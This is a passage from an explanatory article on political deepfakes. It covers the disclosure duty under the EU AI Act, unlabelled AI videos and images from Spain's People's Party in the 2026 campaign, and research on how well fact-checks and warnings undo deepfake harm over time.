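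Viewers don't know what share of fakes a platform catches, so they may be too quick to infer that an unlabeled post is real, or may not infer it at all. Labels could also make people doubt unlabeled posts by reminding them that fakes are common, as the general warnings in Ternovski's experiments did. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in a feed that mixes labeled and unlabeled posts.

### The European disclosure duty

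Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required deepfakes to be disclosed, even in satire. If a work is evidently satirical or artistic, the disclosure may take a form that does not spoil it.

The EU AI Act requires those who make deepfakes professionally to disclose them, but not the platforms that pass them on. Some accounts describe a broader duty. Two days before the duty took effect, Qué!'s *Adiós deepfakes* (2026) said the EU would make labels compulsory on all AI-generated content, and Weikmann and colleagues describe the Act as obliging social media platforms to label such material. By September there was enough uncertainty for the fact-checking unit of RTVE, the Spanish public broadcaster, to publish *Reglamento sobre IA de la UE* (2026), which explains when a notice is compulsory and who has to provide it.

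The misunderstanding could do harm, because someone who thinks the law requires a label on every AI video has good reason to trust a video without one. A forger who works anonymously, or from outside Europe, will not add a label and benefits from that trust.

The law also requires disclosure of the content's origin, not whether it is true, so the disclosure most resembles the plain "AI-generated" banner in the American experiments. That banner lowered belief slightly and hardly affected sharing. Participants also saw a standard banner in the same place each time, while a campaign that writes its own disclosure has little reason to make it noticeable.

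### AI in the Spanish election campaign

Spain's general election campaign in autumn 2026 was an early test of the duty. Between 14 and 17 October, official accounts of the People's Party, the main opposition party, posted three AI-generated images and one AI-generated video of the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, on X. None carried a label, according to *El PP fa la precampanya del 29-N amb fotomuntatges de Sánchez* (2026), on the Catalan-language site ciberpoder.net. One image parodied a photograph of Sánchez kissing his wife, Begoña Gómez, which his Socialist party was using in its campaign. The parody showed him kissing a former minister, José Luis Ábalos, and included a prisoner's orange jumpsuit. It passed 2.8 million views within three days.

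A label would probably have changed few minds about that image, because most Spaniards would recognise it as a joke about a prime minister and a disgraced colleague. The breach matters more because it shows that Spanish voters cannot treat a missing label as evidence that a picture is real. A major party posted unlabelled AI material from its official accounts two months after the law took effect.

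On 21 October the party published a more damaging video, made with the likenesses and cloned voices of people linked to the Socialists. In it, Gómez, the former prime minister José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero and others admit to their alleged crimes, according to *"Então sim, sou esquerdalha". Vídeo de Inteligência Artificial do PP gera polémica* (Salvador, 2026). Token Runner's *The Small Print* (2026) counted about 1.38 million views on X by 28 October and cited figures from the news agency Europa Press of more than 500,000 on Instagram and more than 200,000 on TikTok, for a total of over 2 million.

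Even a large, clear notice that AI had made this video would have corrected very little. It would have told viewers that Gómez and Zapatero did not speak these words, but few can have believed that they did, since people do not usually confess to crimes in an opponent's advertisement. The video's message was that they were guilty, and the notice would not have addressed that claim. The advertisement with the singing James Talarico worked in the same way.

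A label stating that the allegations were false would address the harm, but someone would first have to establish that they were. A fact-checker can show within hours that a voice is cloned, but a court may take years to decide whether somebody committed a crime. At most, a careful fact-checker could add straight away that the confession is invented and proves nothing, which is more informative than "made with AI".

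According to *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP* (Cruz Martín, 2026), Sánchez confirmed on 28 October that Gómez had filed a complaint over the use of her image. The People's Party responded sarcastically, asking whether the Socialists had also filed a complaint against Leire Díez, a former Socialist party member. Gómez's complaint may eventually bring a penalty or a ruling, but in the weeks before the vote it also gave the People's Party another chance to talk about Socialist scandals.

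## Why the experiments disagree, and how long harm and repair last

Dan's fact-check removed most or all of the damage that fake scandal videos did to a politician, but the fact-check of the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes did not restore either politician's reputation. Warnings shown before a video had intermediate results, reducing the effect by about 63 per cent in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment and roughly 40 per cent in the first crash experiment by Spearing and colleagues.

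These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two can't show which difference made their results disagree. The table lists the differences. A dash marks a detail missing from the study's published summary.

| Experiment | Correction | Timing | Person | Outcome | Group that never saw the fake | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Fact-check | – | Invented politician | Opinion, emotions, vote | – | None reported |
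| Pelosi and Buma | Fact-check | After | Real politicians | Belief, opinion | Yes (saw a genuine speech) | 2 and 5 days |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, bribery | Warning | Before | Invented official | Guilt | Yes (confession drowned out) | None |
| Clark and Lewandowsky, vegan influencer | Warning | Before | Invented influencer | Guilt | No | None |
| Spearing and colleagues | Warning | Before | Invented politician, accused by a fake witness | Guilt | Yes (saw no video) | None |
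| Barari and colleagues | General information, accuracy prompts | Before | Real politician | Belief, opinion | Yes | None reported |
| Murphy and colleagues | Researchers' debriefing | After | Real politicians | Memory, opinion, vote | – | 1 week |
| Tenhundfeld and colleagues | Label | During | Real politician | Memory of the label | No | None |
| American and Dutch image tests | Label or note | During | Mostly events, some real people | Belief | No | None |

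### What could explain the conflict

Some of the disagreement is only in the wording. A warning that removes 63 per cent of a fake's effect has "substantially reduced" it, in Dan's phrase, but the fake still influences people, which is what Clark and Lewandowsky emphasise. The results clearly conflict only where Dan found that the damage had disappeared altogether.

Timing may explain why the warnings did worse than Dan's fact-check. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) combined 65 tests of corrections from before deepfakes were common. It reports each average as a correlation, where 0 means the correction had no effect on belief. The last column converts these to standard deviations.

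| Type of correction or misinformation | Correlation | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Rebuttals | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Forewarnings | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Misinformation invented for the study | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| Real-world misinformation | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Political misinformation | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Rebuttals had more than twice the effect of forewarnings. But timing can't explain the Pelosi and Buma result, because participants read the fact-check right after the video.

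Another difference is that Dan invented the politician, while Pelosi and Buma are real. Walter and Murphy found invented misinformation much easier to correct than real-world misinformation, which fits the two fact-check experiments. It does not fit the warning experiments, where Carter and Whittaker were also invented but much of the effect remained. The categories also don't match exactly, because "real-world" misinformation was already circulating outside the laboratory, whereas researchers made the Pelosi deepfake for their study. Only the participants' opinions of Pelosi came from outside it.

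The results might also depend on which outcome is measured. Spearing and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the accusation still had so much effect after their warning, because in earlier research corrections often eliminated the effect of false information on impressions of a person. They suggest the difference arose because those studies used several vague descriptions of behaviour, while their deepfake alleged one specific act. If so, opinions should recover better than verdicts of guilt, which fits Dan's results and theirs. However, the Pelosi and Buma experiment measured opinion and found little repair.

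The explanation that best fits both fact-check results is that a fact-check repairs only the harm that comes from believing the fake. As a rough approximation,

share undone ≈ b × c

where b is the part of the harm that depends on belief and c is the proportion of that belief which the fact-check removes. Suppose a fact-check removes 90 per cent of belief. If 95 per cent of the harm depends on belief, the fact-check undoes about 86 per cent of it. If only 10 per cent does, the same fact-check undoes 9 per cent.

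Participants largely recognised the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes as fake and thought less of the politicians anyway, so b was probably small. The deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen also did harm without being credible. In the bribery experiment, about 30 per cent of the effect remained among people who accepted that the video was fake, which suggests b was around 70 per cent. Dan's viewers knew nothing about the politician that would contradict a scandal, so most of the harm may have come from belief. Nobody has measured b directly, but researchers could do so by attaching the same fact-check to a plausible and an implausible deepfake of the same politician.

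### How much corrections repair in general

*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants to estimate the effect that misinformation still has after a correction. The average was a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations, only just distinguishable from zero. Together with Walter and Murphy's average repair of 0.75 standard deviations, this implies that corrections undo nearly nine tenths of the effect.

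Another meta-analysis seems to contradict this. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were "on average, not successful". Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this result came from pooling two different quantities, how far beliefs moved after a correction (counted as positive) and how much false belief remained (counted as negative). A correction that undid exactly half of a false claim's effect would therefore score zero.

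In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) separated how far corrections moved beliefs, an average of 0.48 standard deviations, from how much of the original effect remained, 0.39. If both figures came from the same experiments, corrections would have undone about 55 per cent of the effect. But Chan and Albarracín point out in their reply (2025) that only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both quantities. Simmons warns against citing either number because the underlying studies differ so much. Chan and Albarracín defend pooling the studies but say they never suggested that corrections had no effect.

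Estimates of how well corrections work against misinformation in general range from about half to nearly nine tenths, depending on which studies one combines. Researchers disagreed about this long before they tested corrections on deepfakes.

Chan and Albarracín also found signs that selective publication adds to the disagreement. The research on repair seemed to be missing studies in which a correction had failed, and the research on persistence seemed to be missing studies in which little misinformation had persisted. Each group of researchers may therefore publish too many of the results it expects. Selective publication is less of a worry with Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, because they preregistered them.

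### What makes a correction stronger or weaker

Corrections work better when they give people a coherent account of what happened. In Walter and Murphy's data, appeals to coherence had an average correlation of 0.55, well above the figure for rebuttals in general. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis of conspiracy beliefs in which fact-checks and alternative explanations also helped modestly. These findings support having the impersonated person explain how the forger made the recording.

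Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when they come after a delay, when people have already encountered the misinformation several times, and when it came from a credible source. A forger can exploit source credibility by impersonating someone viewers trust.

They also found that corrections work better when the original source of the misinformation issues them. A newspaper can retract its own false story, but the source of a deepfake is the forger, who doesn't want to retract it. The impersonated person only appears to be the source, so their denial is less persuasive than an admission of error.

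The corrector's reputation seems to matter too, as it did for denials of rumours. In *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a preregistered experiment, people believed a correction more when the person making it seemed expert and honest.

### From text to video

In the deepfake experiments, the effect that remained after a warning was much larger than Walter and Tukachinsky's average of 0.1 standard deviations. It was 0.6 standard deviations after the specific warning in the bribery experiment. In the second crash experiment, the published test statistics imply that an effect of at least one standard deviation remained in every group, even among viewers who had both a warning and a reason to distrust the witness.

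Neither team tested whether video is harder to correct than text, which would have required giving other participants the same accusation in writing with the same warning. The gap might instead come from the use of warnings, from the invented stories or from asking about guilt minutes after a single vivid clip. Dan did compare formats, but the text fakes did no damage, so there was nothing for a fact-check to repair.

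The factors that help or hinder corrections probably carry over from text to video better than the average effects do. People forget corrections and look for explanations whether they read a story or watched it, but the size of the repair depends much more on the particular fake. Walter and Murphy's low figure for real-world misinformation also suggests that laboratory averages are too high for both text and video.

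### How quickly harm and repair fade

Most deepfake experiments end within minutes of the video. At least 11 of the 20 experiments in Ching and colleagues' review had no delay between watching and answering. The Pelosi and Buma experiment is the main exception, and Petrova reports that the harm had largely faded by the last survey, five days after the first. The Irish participants showed no lasting effect after a week, but the researchers had told them the truth by then, so it is unclear how much of their recovery was due to time.

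Repair can fade too. In *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024), Horvath, Stevens and colleagues surveyed 1,841 people during and after the 2017 British general election. They tested a fact-check of a written claim that an influx of EU migrants had put the National Health Service under "unprecedented pressure". The fact-check explained that immigration cost far less than rising wages, inflation and new treatments. Participants saw it attributed to an independent fact-checker, the left-wing *Guardian* or the right-wing *Daily Telegraph*, while a control group saw no fact-check.

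| Source of the fact-check | Gain in accuracy immediately (5-point scale) | Gain about 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Independent fact-checker | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| *The Guardian* | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| *The Daily Telegraph* | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The differences between sources were too small to be statistically significant, although people who had voted to leave the EU largely resisted the *Guardian* version. By the second survey the average gain had fallen from 0.26 to 0.03, and the margin of error allows for at most about half of the original gain to have survived. The published regression also implies that the control group's beliefs hardly changed between the surveys, so the corrected participants must have drifted back towards the false claim. This happened even though the fact-check offered an alternative explanation, which makes a correction stronger at first but may not make it last.

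Newer research on written claims has produced similar results. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that followed 6,983 people over time. The effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks, and Chae and colleagues found no durable belief echoes of the kind Thorson described. In the second experiment, which tested claims about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, some participants later received a reminder to think about whether the claims were accurate. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, the correction weakened after five to seven days without a reminder but could last up to two weeks with one.

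Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) offers contrary evidence, citing 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which the effects of fact-checks lasted more than two weeks. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, but other people ran the experiments. The effects of fact-checks may last longer on some topics than on others.

### If both fade

When a correction wears off, people tend to return to what they thought before. In the British panel this made beliefs less accurate, because many participants had believed the claim about migrants before the experiment began. The same tendency may help someone impersonated in a deepfake that viewers saw once, because viewers formed their earlier opinion before seeing the fake. A well-known politician may therefore recover without any correction. A private person may not recover if viewers had no earlier opinion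 to return to, but no experiment has followed viewers of a deepfake of a stranger long enough to find out.

How much a correction helps in the meantime depends on whether the repair fades faster than the harm. In the table's invented example, a fake lowers the mayor's rating by 10 points, and this harm halves every four days. A fact-check undoes 80 per cent of the harm on the first day.

| Day | Points lost, no fact-check | Points lost, repair also halves every 4 days | Points lost, repair halves every 2 days |
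|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the last column, the mayor's rating gets worse for a few days after the fact-check, because viewers forget the correction sooner than the accusation. The share of the harm undone over the whole period equals the share undone at first, multiplied by the half-life of the repair and divided by the half-life of the harm. Here that is 80 per cent × 2 ÷ 4, or 40 per cent.

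Experiments on written claims give some support to the last column. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, the effects of both the misinformation and the correction shrank after a delay. Judging from the test statistics, the first roughly halved and the second fell by about 70 per cent. *You don't have to tell a story!* also reports that corrections were less effective after a delay and attributes this to ordinary forgetting, since participants' average memory score fell from 0.81 to 0.62.

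If anything, the deepfake evidence suggests that harm fades sooner than the effect of a correction. The harm to Pelosi and Buma largely faded within five days, while the effects of fact-checks of written claims seem to last one to two weeks. But these durations are hard to compare, because the first is for opinions of a person and the second is for beliefs about facts.

By day 16 of the example, corrected and uncorrected viewers would give the mayor almost the same rating. A researcher who surveyed only those two groups might conclude that the fact-check had failed, when there was little harm left to repair. The researcher could tell these two explanations apart by also surveying people who never saw the fake.

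Fading also doesn't reverse decisions that people have already made. If voters see the fake two days before an election, its effect needs to last only two days to influence their votes, and a correction needs to last only that long to counter it. An employer who dismisses someone over a fake recording may think better of that person a week later, but the person has still lost the job.

### Fakes that people see many times

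Viewers in experiments usually see a fake once, but a successful deepfake may keep appearing in someone's feed for weeks. In the example above, if someone saw the fake every four days, the loss would reach 15 points after the second viewing and 17.5 after the third. After many viewings, it would rise to almost 20 points each time and fall to just under 10 before the next. These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumes that each viewing does as much harm as the first.

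In the Pelosi experiment, a second viewing lowered Americans' opinion of her further but did not make the video more believable. Research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones, helps explain why belief did not rise. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, falling to 0.17 for news headlines. They note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, and these would include Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Repetition may therefore do more harm when a fake is plausible, because it could raise belief as well as lower opinion.

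Experiments may also understate the effect of repetition by asking people to judge what they see. The illusory truth effect was 0.10 when participants judged a statement's truth at first exposure, compared with 0.47 when they took it in passively, as people do when they scroll through a feed. Ye and colleagues found similar effects for written and spoken statements, but they did not compare either with video.

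Corrections can weaken the effect of repetition. When statements came with some indication that they were false, repetition on average made people believe them slightly less. Feedback that a statement was false worked best. Simple labels made no reliable difference, but only five results tested them. A fact-check may therefore protect people against later viewings better than a platform label.

That protection has limits. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, participants' judgements about COVID-19 improved after they saw accurate information and worsened again if they then saw misinformation. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections also work less well when the misinformation has been repeated beforehand. In the British panel, by contrast, the fact-check worked about equally well however often people had heard the claim about migrants, although those who had heard it more often believed it more.

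Repeating the correction seems safer than some fact-checkers once feared. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, participants who read only a fact-check were no more likely, after a delay, to believe the claim than people who had never seen it. Among participants who had read the false claim, a fact-check lowered belief by about 2.0 points immediately and 1.2 points after the delay. These claims were written, however, and a fact-check that replays a deepfake shows the fake again. The reminders that Chae and colleagues tested avoid this problem because they do not repeat the full fact-check.
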